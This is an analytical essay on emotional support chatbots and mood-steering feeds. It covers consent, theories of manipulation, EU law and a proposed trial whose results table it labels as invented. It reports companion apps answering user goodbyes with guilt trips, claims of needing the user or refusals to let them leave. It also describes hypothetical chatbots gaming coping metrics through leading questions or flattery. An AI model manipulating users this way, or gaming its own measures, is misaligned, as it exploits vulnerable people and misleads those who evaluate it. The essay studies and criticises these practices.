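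*Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), a researcher's account of using ChatGPT during three years of panic attacks, illustrates why heavy use can be a bad sign. The researcher writes that continued use could reflect unresolved fear, while leaving the chat could make room for other activities and support. Studies of digital treatments, however, usually treat dropout as a problem.

The conflict may be weaker than it looks. A general-purpose chatbot gets much of its use from other tasks, so a company could lose some late-night conversations about coworkers with little effect on total use. Satisfied users may recommend it to friends. An employer or health insurer might also pay for better coping rather than more use. Still, a team whose bonus depends on return visits has little reason to build the fourth step.

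### Rewarding independence without abandoning people

User satisfaction would be a poor replacement for engagement as a measure. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that among people playing strategy games with an AI assistant, those who felt least successful with its help did best when they later played without it. People who thought aloud more while using the assistant also did better alone. These are correlations from games, but they make it plausible that people can feel unsuccessful during practice that helps them.

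A company could instead measure how much of each reappraisal users wrote themselves, whether they came back with a new problem or the same one, and how well they said they had recovered from upsets they handled alone. *Can I Trust My Body?* suggests also checking whether people return to what they need or want to do before their distress has completely gone.

All of these measures can become unreliable once a company trains a chatbot to improve them or pays for improvement. A chatbot could ask leading questions until Anna typed the reappraisal it had in mind, which would count as her own work. It could reduce repeat visits by being curt. It could raise her reports of coping by praising her, or by asking only on good days. Checking on a random sample of users, including those who have left, would prevent some of this, because a chatbot that drove people away would get credit for their independence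 only if they were coping well.

The more serious danger is withdrawing help from people who still need it. In the Mental Health America study, the most upset users said they learned the least, so a company that had to show quick progress would have a reason to neglect them. It might also count a depressed person who stops writing as a success. Following the suggestion to stop answering repeated questions might help someone caught in reassurance seeking, but it could endanger a woman who asks every week whether her partner's violence is normal. It would be safer for the chatbot to gradually do less for the user while remaining available, and to pause that reduction in a crisis.

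### A withdrawal test

Researchers in education already test what people can do after AI help ends. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in which unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48%. Once the tutor was gone, these students did 17% worse in an exam than students who had never had it. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI for reading problems later solved 76% of such problems alone, compared with 89% in the control group. They also skipped more of them. Testing people only while they had the AI would have missed both effects.

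A similar test for emotion regulation could run as follows:

1. Randomly assign people to no system, a chatbot that only brings relief, or a chatbot that builds skill and fades its help. The two chatbots should be equally warm and available, and sessions should be equally long.
2. Let people use them for eight weeks, and record which upsets they take to the chatbot and how much better they feel.
3. Withdraw both chatbots for two weeks before testing anyone, so that people have time to get over losing a familiar habit.
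4. Upset everyone in the same new way, let them handle it alone, and measure how far their negative feeling falls. Also ask them to rate everyday upsets as they happen.
5. Measure their range of strategies and their regulation self-efficacy.
6. Repeat the tests three months later, then restore access and record who returns and what for.

The trial needs a group with no system, which Wang's experiment lacked. In *Moodie* (2026), people reported less rumination after a week with either a purpose-built chatbot or ordinary GPT-4o. The two groups did not differ, so both chatbots may have helped, or neither. Some people assigned to no system will use another chatbot, so researchers would need to record such use. If many do, the trial will compare the study's chatbots with whatever people ordinarily use.

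The tests should also let people handle one upset however they like before asking them to reappraise another. *The Effects of Expressive Arts Therapy on Emotion Regulation and Aggression* uses the second kind of task, in which people reinterpret unpleasant pictures and then rate them. It acknowledges that the task may not show whether people reappraise spontaneously or how flexible they are.

To measure the range of strategies people have, researchers could record which ones they use in daily life and ask how else they might have handled each upset. They could also adapt an exercise from *Cognitive reappraisal training as an intervention in patients with functional movement disorders*, which asks people for as many less upsetting interpretations as possible of a situation, such as a friend forgetting to water their plants. The exercise covers only reappraisal, so someone could do well on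 it and still have no other strategy. Researchers also need to compare people's self-efficacy scores with how well they actually recover from upsets.

The following results are invented. They show how far negative feeling falls on a seven-point scale when people handle the new upset alone:

| Group | Before the trial | After two weeks without the chatbot | Difference from no system | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
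| Adults, no system | 0.80 | 0.82 | | |
| Adults, relief only | 0.80 | 0.81 | −0.01 | Replace |
| Adults, skill building | 0.80 | 1.07 | +0.25 | Support |
| Age 15, no system | 0.60 | 0.85 | | |
| Age 15, relief only | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.15 | Erode |
| Age 15, skill building | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.10 | Support |

Like Dan in the earlier table, the teenagers in the relief-only group improve, but by less than they would have without the chatbot. For the adults, the result counts as replacement only if they used the chatbot regularly and felt better afterwards. Otherwise, the chatbot had no effect.

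Replacement is also the hardest of the three to establish, because a small trial can fail to find a difference that exists. Researchers have to decide beforehand how small a difference would be too small to matter, say 0.10 points. If recovery scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, roughly what Wang's results imply, then an 80% chance of confirming that two truly equal groups differ by less than this requires

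**people per group = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × (0.5 / 0.10)² ≈ 428**

Six groups of that size would total nearly 2,600 people, and each difference in the table would have a margin of error of about 0.07 points. With only 40 people per group, the margin would be about 0.22, so the teenagers' loss of 0.15 would not be statistically significant, and a careless reader might mistake it for replacement.

The follow-up would show whether the loss lasts. If the teenagers in the relief-only group have caught up three months later, the chatbot may only have delayed their learning. If the gap is still 0.15 points or has grown, the harm is more serious. Whether people return to the chatbot is harder to interpret, so researchers would also need to look at why they come back and how well they recover on their own.

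## What it takes to consent to having one's mood steered

People who joined a trial like that would know that researchers were trying to change how they felt, but the 689,003 people in Facebook's best-known experiment did not. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of their friends' emotional posts to see whether this would change the emotions they themselves expressed. Soon after the results came out in 2014, the editor-in-chief of the journal that published them questioned whether Facebook had properly obtained users' consent (Verma, 2014, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*).

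### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

Kramer and colleagues, who ran the experiment, counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. Some users saw fewer positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones. When a user loaded the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. A post left out once might appear the next time, and users could always find it on the friend's own page. Control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random.

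When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions spread through social networks, but they measured what people wrote, not how they felt. Someone whose friends seem less cheerful may share less good news without feeling any worse.

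Steering people's moods requires their consent even when the average effect is tiny. Facebook drew its sample from everyone who viewed the site in English, so the sample almost certainly included people who were depressed or grieving, and an average can't show how they reacted.

Kramer and colleagues wrote that all users had accepted Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined, "constituting informed consent for this research". But PBS reported that Facebook did not list research among its uses of people's data until May 2012, four months after the experiment. Facebook replied that users had consented under its policy whether or not it included the word "research" (Vincent, 2014, *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*).

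Verma accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules on research with human participants. Cornell University, where the other two researchers had worked, had decided that its own ethics rules didn't apply either, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Verma was still concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

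### The defence that feeds change all the time

Defenders of the experiment pointed out that Facebook constantly alters its feed anyway. One defender, Yarkoni (2014), had assumed that most users knew this. After reading the reactions for two days, he conceded in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook* that a surprisingly large number did not. So the fact that the practice was routine doesn't show that users accepted it.

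The bioethicist Michelle Meyer makes a better argument in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015). She imagines a chief executive who suspects that employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them what their peers save. The executive could send the letter to everyone without causing outrage, but if she sent it to half of them to find out whether it works, people might accuse her of experimenting on her staff. Meyer calls this the A/B illusion, because sending everyone the untested letter also has unknown effects that nobody has agreed to.

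She thinks Facebook's feed was a similar case. Some earlier studies suggested that friends' good news made people feel worse about their own lives, while others suggested that friends' bad news depressed them. According to PR Daily's *Facebook apologizes for psychological experiment; explains new research guidelines*, Facebook's technology chief later said the company should have considered non-experimental methods. But the studies that had reached opposite conclusions were non-experimental.

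It is less clear that people are prone to this illusion. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, report that people don't dislike a company's experiment more than they dislike the worst policy it tests. If so, Facebook's users may have objected to a feed that hid their friends' good news, and might have been just as angry if Facebook had hidden it from everyone.

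Meyer defends only low-risk experiments that study a company's effects on its own users and would give useless results if people knew about them. She thinks the researchers should have sought an ethics review and told users afterwards. She also accepts that a company should stop some practices, such as skewing an election through its feed, instead of testing them. Her argument therefore establishes only that if a company may steer moods without asking, it may also measure the results.

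Asking for consent might not have ruined Facebook's experiment. Facebook could have asked people to agree to a change in their feeds during some unspecified week. The participants in the later experiment on X had agreed to take part, and hostile posts still affected their anger. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) advises researchers who run such experiments to show a consent form as early as possible, explain what data they do and don't collect, and let people withdraw without penalty.

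### What makes consent valid

In medicine, consent is valid if a person capable of deciding agrees voluntarily and with enough information, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says consent must also be specific and reversible. Its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) concern personal data, but most of the reasoning also applies to steering moods.

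To get valid consent from Anna, a company would first have to tell her what it is trying to do. Saying that it wants to improve her experience wouldn't be enough, and the EDPB's guidelines give that as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. Under one common standard in medicine, doctors have to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant. By that standard, the company should also tell Anna if it earns more when she keeps watching, because this affects how far she should trust its choices.

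Anna also has to understand what she is agreeing to. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that valid consent requires this as well as competence and voluntariness. But Bromwich and Millum (2013) think consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand everything the other side ought to disclose. This seems sensible for mood steering. Anna needs to know that software is guessing her mood, but not how it does so. Some philosophers go further and require only a fair opportunity to understand. Facebook's users didn't have even that, because the policy in January 2012 didn't mention research.

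The EDPB says consent is not voluntary if a company refuses to serve people who decline something the service doesn't need. The company can't excuse this by saying that people could use a rival's app instead. It also can't punish people for withdrawing consent. In one of the EDPB's examples, a lifestyle app works poorly after a user stops it from recording her movements, although it never needed that data. In another, a shopper withdraws permission to track her tastes and gets general discounts instead of personal ones. The EDPB considers only the first a penalty. Similarly, if Anna turns mood steering off, the app can fairly stop showing her the calming videos, but the rest of it should work as before.

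Specific consent covers only one purpose. The EDPB describes a cable company that has permission to use people's viewing habits to suggest films, but needs new permission to use them for other companies' advertising. Likewise, if Anna tells an app she is stressed so that it will calm her, the company would have to ask again before using that information to decide when to show her advertisements.

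Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, according to the summary of the guidelines in Global Compliance News (2020). Scrolling or swiping never counts as agreement, so a video app can't treat Anna's swipe to the next video as permission. But withdrawing consent protects people's moods less well than their data. A company can delete its record of Anna's moods, but if months of steering have weakened her ability to handle a quarrel, turning the steering off won't immediately restore that ability.

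### Four separate agreements

The EDPB wants a separate choice for each purpose. Mood steering involves at least four things that Anna could reasonably accept or refuse separately:

- **The target mood.** She may want to be calm on the way home but not on the way to a meeting where she plans to object to something.
- **The inference.** She may be willing to tell the app that she is stressed, but not to let it work this out from her typing.
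- **The method.** She may want a more cheerful feed, but not if the app achieves this by hiding a friend's post about a death in the family.
- **The long-term effects.** She may accept relief tonight but not a gradual loss of her ability to manage without the app.

The last is the hardest to consent to, because nobody yet knows the effects. In medicine, patients can still give informed consent when doctors don't know a treatment's side effects because research is still early. In the same way, a company could honestly tell Anna that it doesn't know whether regular use will make her better or worse at handling upsets alone. But this excuse weakens the longer the company avoids finding out, so Meyer's case for testing also supports informed consent.

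Even good information may not be enough for 15-year-old Dan, who would have to judge the value of a skill he hasn't fully developed yet. It would be safer not to offer him continuous mood steering until trials with people his age show that it doesn't slow their learning.

### Agreeing while upset

Suppose Anna is crying at midnight when the app offers to monitor her mood from now on so that it can comfort her sooner. She accepts, though she would have refused at breakfast. Medical ethicists worry about a similar problem, undue inducement, in which an offer is so attractive that people can't properly consider the risks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who have examined undue inducement think it happens less often than this worry assumes. A lack of good alternatives doesn't invalidate consent, since a dying patient can consent to an unpleasant drug that will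 save her life. And if distress always invalidated consent, nobody who was upset could ask for comfort.

It makes more sense to limit what Anna can agree to in that state. One calming video commits her to very little, so a tap is enough to consent to it. Permanent monitoring would also affect her on days when she feels fine, so if she agrees to it at midnight, her permission should expire the next day unless she confirms it.

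Refusals should count for more than consent. A person's refusal of a medical intervention often stands even when she lacks the capacity or information to give valid consent. If Anna tells a chatbot to stop trying to calm her down, it should stop, however upset she is. It could still tell her where to get urgent help if she seemed to be in danger.

### Binding a later self

Anna may also know in advance that she will choose badly when she is angry. On Sunday, she tells the app to show her pottery for only 20 minutes and then ask what happened at work. On Thursday, after another quarrel, she wants more pottery when the 20 minutes are up.

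In medicine, a capable adult can refuse treatment even if she has repeatedly consented to it. Her advance instructions apply only if she loses the capacity to decide, and being angry on a train doesn't take away that capacity. So Anna should be able to overrule on Thursday what she decided on Sunday. The app could show her Sunday's message first, or make her wait a minute, which would give her earlier decision some influence without forcing it on her.

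Following an earlier instruction is easier to justify when it only asks the chatbot to withhold something. Someone who keeps seeking reassurance about her health might ask a chatbot not to answer the same question more than twice. When it later declines to answer, it isn't doing anything to her that she has refused. A right to refuse treatment also doesn't include a right to demand it. For example, patients on a transplant waiting list have no right to insist on the next available organ. But the chatbot user's situation might change in a way she didn't foresee, such as when she develops a real symptom, so she should be able to cancel the instruction, perhaps after a day's delay. The instruction should never apply in an emergency.

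### When support begins during other work

People who get emotional support from a chatbot often didn't set out to. Anna might ask for help with an email to her coworker, mention that she is furious, and receive sympathy along with the draft. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* cites company reports that about 3% of interactions with general-purpose chatbots involve emotional support. In the 28-day trial described earlier, people with no assigned topic also came to prefer AI more for personal issues, so such support may change people's habits even when they didn't plan on it.

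Anna has arguably consented to a kind word from the chatbot, because that is a normal response to someone who says she is furious. Her consent would be tacit. A patient consents in the same way when she doesn't protest as a nurse approaches with a syringe, because by convention her silence means agreement. But there is no convention that the chatbot may store a record of Anna's anger or encourage her to come back for comfort, so it would need to ask her about those.

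*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* proposes telling people when they sign up that conversations may come to involve emotional support and may change whom they turn to. It also proposes a brief notice whenever a conversation shifts from a task to emotional support. To time this notice, the system would have to check everyone's conversations about work for emotion, and it would sometimes mistake a joke for distress.

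It might work better for the chatbot to ask, "Do you want to finish the email or talk about what happened?" It would still have to detect that Anna had mentioned a feeling, but a mistake would be less awkward. Anna could also decide where the conversation goes, instead of finding out after it had changed.

### Who sets the goal and who picks the content

How much a company has to ask depends largely on whether the user or the system sets the mood goal, and which of them picks the content:

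| Who sets the goal | Who picks the content | Example | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | User | Anna wants to calm down and searches for a pottery video | None for steering, but the app needs permission to infer her mood from the search |
| User | System | Anna picks Chill on Deezer's mood wheel, and software picks the songs | Her choice covers the target mood; the company should explain the method and any long-term risk |
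| System | User | A search engine labels pages "feel better" or "feel worse", and Anna picks one | She should know what the labels are for and be able to hide them |
| System | System | An app decides that Anna needs cheering up and picks videos to do it | She should agree beforehand to the target, the inference and the method, and know what is uncertain about long-term effects |

Each time Anna picks Chill, she consents to being steered toward that mood, and no form is needed. But her consent lasts only while the software chooses songs to suit that mood. If it starts choosing whatever keeps her listening longest, the company has replaced her goal with its own.

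Users who pick their own content also have less control than it seems if the system has already removed everything that doesn't fit its goal. For example, if Anna can pick only from ten cheerful videos, she isn't really choosing her mood.

The last arrangement needs the most consent because Anna makes neither choice. This is how ESMR works, a simulated recommender that starts trying to improve users' moods after three bad or neutral days. A company that used it with real people should ask for their consent before the first bad spell, and give the ordinary feed to anyone who refuses.

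A feed that ranks only by engagement doesn't fit any row, since nobody has set a mood goal. Asking for consent to every side effect would be impractical, because almost any feed changes moods somehow. But if a company has good evidence that its ranking makes people angrier, it should tell users, because a reasonable user would want to know.

### Consent without constant notices

A video may calm Anna less if she reads on a banner that it is there to calm her. The banner could break her absorption, or make her keep checking whether she feels calmer. Doctors face a related problem because expecting a side effect can cause it, which is called the nocebo effect. Most philosophers who discuss this accept withholding some information when the effect would be severe and unavoidable. But prominent bioethicists condemn deceiving patients with placebos, even to make them feel better. By analogy, a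 company might leave out a detail that would spoil the benefit, but it shouldn't conceal that it is steering people's moods.

This objection counts against putting a notice on every video, but Anna can agree beforehand and then watch undisturbed. The EDPB suggests giving information in layers to avoid disrupting people's use of a product. The app could put one line at the top of the feed, such as "Choosing calming videos until 7 pm", and explain the method and the data it uses on a separate page. An off switch next to that line could bring back the ordinary feed immediately.

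The app could also ask Anna every month whether she wants to continue, preferably on a day when she isn't upset. It might tell her that she used the setting on 14 evenings and ask how she has been handling quarrels without it. This would give her a chance to notice an effect she couldn't have known about when she first agreed.

Many people will dismiss such a request without reading it, as they do with terms of service, so the steering should stop if Anna doesn't answer. Piccardi and colleagues recommend something similar for experiments, where a browser extension can turn itself off at the end. If Anna then finds the steering off on a bad evening, she should be able to turn it back on for that evening with a single tap.

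## When steering is manipulation, and what the law forbids

An app that has Anna's permission to calm her can still manipulate her, for example by making her feel guilty when she wants to stop. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and Klenk (2024) argues in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that designers who start from different definitions will probably build different systems. If manipulation has to be hidden, a company can end it by putting up a notice, but if manipulation means giving people unwarranted feelings, the company has to stop causing those feelings.

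Three cases show the differences. Anna asks a music service for a calming playlist and gets one. A video feed detects that she is sad and, without telling her, shows her cheerful clips so that she keeps watching. When she says goodnight to a companion chatbot, it replies that it exists only for her and begs her to stay.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as deliberately hidden influence on someone's decisions. Persuasion offers people reasons or incentives, and coercion leaves them only one acceptable option. In both cases, people know what is happening to them. A manipulated person acts on someone else's plan while believing the decision was entirely their own. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as a bias or a low mood. Tailoring the influence to the particular person makes it more effective, but only the hiddenness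 is strictly necessary for it to count as manipulation.

The playlist passes this test, even if Anna doesn't know how the software scores songs. Susser and colleagues make a similar point about graphic warnings on cigarette packs. Smokers don't need to know the psychology behind the pictures, because they can see roughly why the government put them there. But if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the warnings to move people from smoking to drinking, smokers would rightly feel manipulated. The playlist would also become manipulative if the service secretly chose whichever songs kept Anna listening.

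The feed is a clear case of manipulation on this account, and it would still be one if the clips did Anna good. In one of the paper's examples, friends who want you to drink less post articles about the calories in alcohol because they know you worry about your weight. You agree that you should drink less, but they have still manipulated you.

The companion is a harder case for Susser and colleagues, who deny that open guilt trips are manipulation. On their view, if Anna knows that the chatbot is trying to make her feel guilty, she can weigh that fact like any other. If she can't resist, the chatbot has coerced her, and if she could have resisted but didn't, she has acted on a bad reason. This seems wrong, because people commonly call some open tactics manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure as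 examples that are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues could reply that the companion hides something, such as the company's interest in longer chats. But then they would have to say that a user who knew about that interest and kept chatting out of guilt was not manipulated.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, adds that on this view an influence stops being manipulative as soon as the target sees through it. Whether a company has manipulated someone would then depend partly on how alert that person was, and the obvious remedy would be to educate users instead of restraining companies. Susser and colleagues partly avoid this problem by concentrating on manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people. A feed could count as a manipulative practice even if Anna guessed what it was doing.

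### Unwarranted feelings

Noggle's account of manipulation in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) does not require secrecy. He thinks a person manipulates someone by trying to move her beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator considers ideal for her. Ideally, beliefs are true and relevant, desires match what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions fit the situation. In one example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. On Gretel's turn, Hansel sulks so that her sympathy will make his preference count for more than it should, which is manipulation even if she knows exactly what he is doing.

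The companion does much the same to Anna. Nobody suffers when she goes to bed, so her guilt is unwarranted, and whoever designed the plea presumably knows that. The playlist is fine because it moves her towards a feeling that fits her own reasons. Similarly, Noggle counts a psychologist's conditioning as therapy when it gives patients desires that fit what they believe they have reason to do.

Noggle's account fits the feed less well. If the company sincerely thinks Anna would be better off cheerful, cheering her up isn't manipulation, even if the company does it secretly. It would be manipulation if the company thought her sadness was appropriate, perhaps because a friend had died, or if it tempted her to keep watching when it believed she had more reason to sleep. So tempting people to watch more wouldn't be manipulation if the company believed that more watching was good for everyone.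 Noggle accepts results like this. He thinks a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating people, though the racist may be doing something worse.

Software adds a further problem, because a ranking algorithm has no opinion about how sad Anna should be, and its engineers may never have considered the question.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own account deals with this better. On his 2021 definition, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person has for doing so. He originally called this carelessness, but changed the word to indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) because many manipulators plan carefully. He also replaced intention with function. A recommender system can have the function of keeping people engaged even if nobody intended its effect on any particular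 user.

The feed is therefore manipulative even if the company is open about what it does and means well. It picks clips because they keep Anna watching, regardless of whether she has any reason to watch them. An ordinary feed ranked by engagement would also manipulate her into watching, although any change in her mood would be a side effect. The companion's plea is also manipulative, whether a designer wrote it or the chatbot learned it in training.

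But the playlist may count too. Slow piano music doesn't show Anna why she should be calm, and the service picks it purely for its effect. Klenk acknowledges that his account could classify too much as manipulation. He could reply that manipulation isn't always wrong, since he suspects it is often permissible for parents to manipulate young children. A better reply is that Anna already knows her reasons for wanting to be calm, and the playlist is her way of acting on them.

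| Case | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calming playlist Anna asked for | No | No | Possibly, but harmless |
| Feed that secretly cheers her up to keep her watching | Yes | Only if the company thinks this is bad for her | Yes |
| Companion that makes leaving feel guilty | Not if she sees what it is doing | Yes, if its designer thinks the guilt is unwarranted | Yes |

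Other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. This fits the companion well, since it makes leaving unpleasant, but not the feed, which puts no pressure on Anna. Some therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this definition doesn't explain what the two have in common. That matters little for judging a product, because we can ask both whether the influence would still work if users understood it and whether the product makes it unpleasant to refuse.

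### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

The companion's plea is based on real apps. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user says goodbye. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in longer ones. An app can therefore use a goodbye as a sign that someone is about to leave, while there is still time to change their mind.

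The researchers ran 200 conversations with each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the app received a preset farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". No real user wrote these farewells, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells". Two of the researchers then classified the apps' replies.

PolyBuzz replied manipulatively 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. These five averaged 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, never replied manipulatively. It focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Including it would lower the average to about 31%.

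De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. The participants then sent a preset goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app, read one goodbye and the reply to it, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

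| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that the user will miss something | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm or forbids leaving | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
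| Says it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Another 3% of manipulative replies simply ignored the goodbye, which the experiments didn't test. Some replies used more than one tactic.

When the chatbot pleaded that it needed the user, people stayed only 26 seconds longer than after the neutral reply, and guilt didn't explain the difference. Participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, so they had little relationship to feel guilty about. Someone who had talked to it every night for a year might react differently. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the manipulative replies, some of them mainly to object, but it didn't explain why they stayed longer.

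Others kept writing out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people wrote at least one more message, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. More than half of those who received the needy plea answered it courteously. One participant reassured a pleading chatbot that it had been "more than enough". Much of the extra engagement therefore came from people trying to leave without being rude, but an engagement chart would count it as success.

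The most effective reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," worked by making people curious. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it was about as effective after five minutes of conversation as after 15. It made people more curious than the neutral reply did, but it didn't make them expect more enjoyment from continuing.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of the manipulation itself. The neutral reply wished people a calm and peaceful day, which ends a conversation, while the manipulative replies gave them something to answer. A friendly "Where are you off to?" might also have kept people for a minute, but the researchers didn't test an innocent reply like that.

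The results on quitting are even less reliable, because people were judging an imagined app from a single exchange. The neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now", was also rather curt, which may have put people off. Still, needy and controlling replies made people much more inclined to quit. Hinting that they would miss something did not, although people rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply. If real users behave the same way, companies would lose customers by sending needy or controlling replies, but they would have little commercial reason to stop hinting that users will miss something, which is the tactic that works best.

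The audit can't show that anyone designed these replies to keep users. De Freitas and colleagues write that some apps actively exploit goodbyes, but they leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions or from training. On three of the apps, they talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and some of these may be possessive because their creators wrote them that way. This uncertainty matters if manipulation requires intention, as Susser and colleagues and Noggle hold. On Klenk's account, the replies could be manipulative even if nobody designed them to keep users.

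### Manipulation and erosion are separate problems

None of these experiments tested how well people handled their emotions afterwards, and their results can't tell us. Whether a system manipulates Anna depends on how it influences her, while erosion depends on how well she later copes alone. Either can happen without the other:

| | Anna's capacity stays intact | Anna's capacity erodes |
|---|---|---|
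| No manipulation | She plays a calming playlist on an occasional bad evening | A chatbot soothes her every night, as she asked, until she stops trying anything else |
| Manipulation | A feed secretly slips in one cheerful clip after a bad day | A companion plays on her guilt every night, and she loses the habit of calming herself |

Wang's reassuring chatbot may belong in the top right, though the experiment couldn't show whether it eroded anything.

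A hidden influence could even improve someone's capacity to regulate their emotions. A chatbot might pretend not to know any other explanation for the coworker's temper, so that Anna has to find one herself. Susser and colleagues would count this deception as manipulation, but she may handle the next quarrel better because of it.

Fixing one problem can therefore leave the other unsolved. Telling Anna that a chatbot is there to comfort her removes the secrecy but gives her no more practice at calming herself. Visible help may also lower her confidence, which is a reason to help her differently but doesn't justify steering her in secret.

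### What the EU's AI Act bans

The European Union's AI Act bans two kinds of harmful influence. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It requires no manipulative technique, but the system must still distort behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

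In some ways the Act goes further than the philosophers do. Its preamble includes techniques that people notice but can't control or resist, so an open guilt trip could qualify. Noggle thought manipulation was a poor candidate for punishment because outsiders can seldom establish what the manipulator intended. The Act reduces this difficulty by covering systems that distort behaviour even if that wasn't their objective. In its guidelines on the bans, published in February 2025, the European Commission also recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its developer intending it. The guidelines aren't binding, but they show how the Commission reads the law.

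The requirement of significant harm excludes most everyday steering. In an example close to the playlist, the guidelines describe a music platform that infers listeners' emotions and picks songs to match, while limiting how many depressing ones they hear. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely in that case. The feed might well use a manipulative technique, but an extra hour of cheerful clips would rarely be a significant harm, and neither would the 26 seconds that the needy plea added. De Freitas and colleagues think the goodbye tactics fit the Act's description of manipulation, but the ban also requires significant harm.

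A companion could break the law if its effects were much more serious. The guidelines describe an app that uses human-like emotional cues to make people dependent on it, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. The Act's preamble also says that harm can accumulate over time, so a regulator wouldn't have to find it in a single conversation.

The ban on exploiting vulnerability protects Dan more than Anna. He is 15, and age is on the Act's list of vulnerabilities. Because a bad evening is not on the list, a system that exploits Anna's sadness falls under this ban only if her sadness is connected to something on the list, such as a disability.

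### Emotion recognition and feeds in Europe

The Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, but they apply only when software infers emotions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. According to the Commission's guidelines, this includes inferring emotion from how someone types, but not from what they write. So the rules can cover a music recommender that measures how long Anna holds down each key, but not a chatbot that infers from her messages that she is furious. This is odd, because chatbots can infer far more about people's feelings from their words than watches have so far been able to infer from their pulse.

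Even when emotion recognition uses biometric data, the Act bans it only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Elsewhere, companies that use it must tell the people concerned from 2 August 2026. The Act also classes such systems as high-risk, which adds duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from the same date, but the EU has since moved to postpone them to December 2027.

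The Digital Services Act, another European law, matters more for feeds. It has applied in full since February 2024 and forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce serious risks to people's physical and mental well-being, and offer at least one version of the feed that isn't based on profiling. On those platforms, Anna can switch to a feed that doesn't use her past behaviour to choose what she sees. But the law doesn't require a platform to find out whether its usual feed makes her worse at calming herself.

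Another part of the AI Act, which applies from August 2026, requires chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. This does little about chatbots that claim to have feelings. A child who believes that a chatbot can be sad has more reason to feel guilty about leaving it, even if she knows it is an AI. In *KI-Chatbots* (Nicolaus, 2026), an article for the German newsroom Correctiv, Germany's consumer federation reports that ChatGPT told a 13-year-old that reading her message made it sad. Snapchat's My AI wrote that it was happy to help her. Nicolaus concludes that European law so far offers little protection against emotional dependence and manipulation by chatbots.

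### California and China

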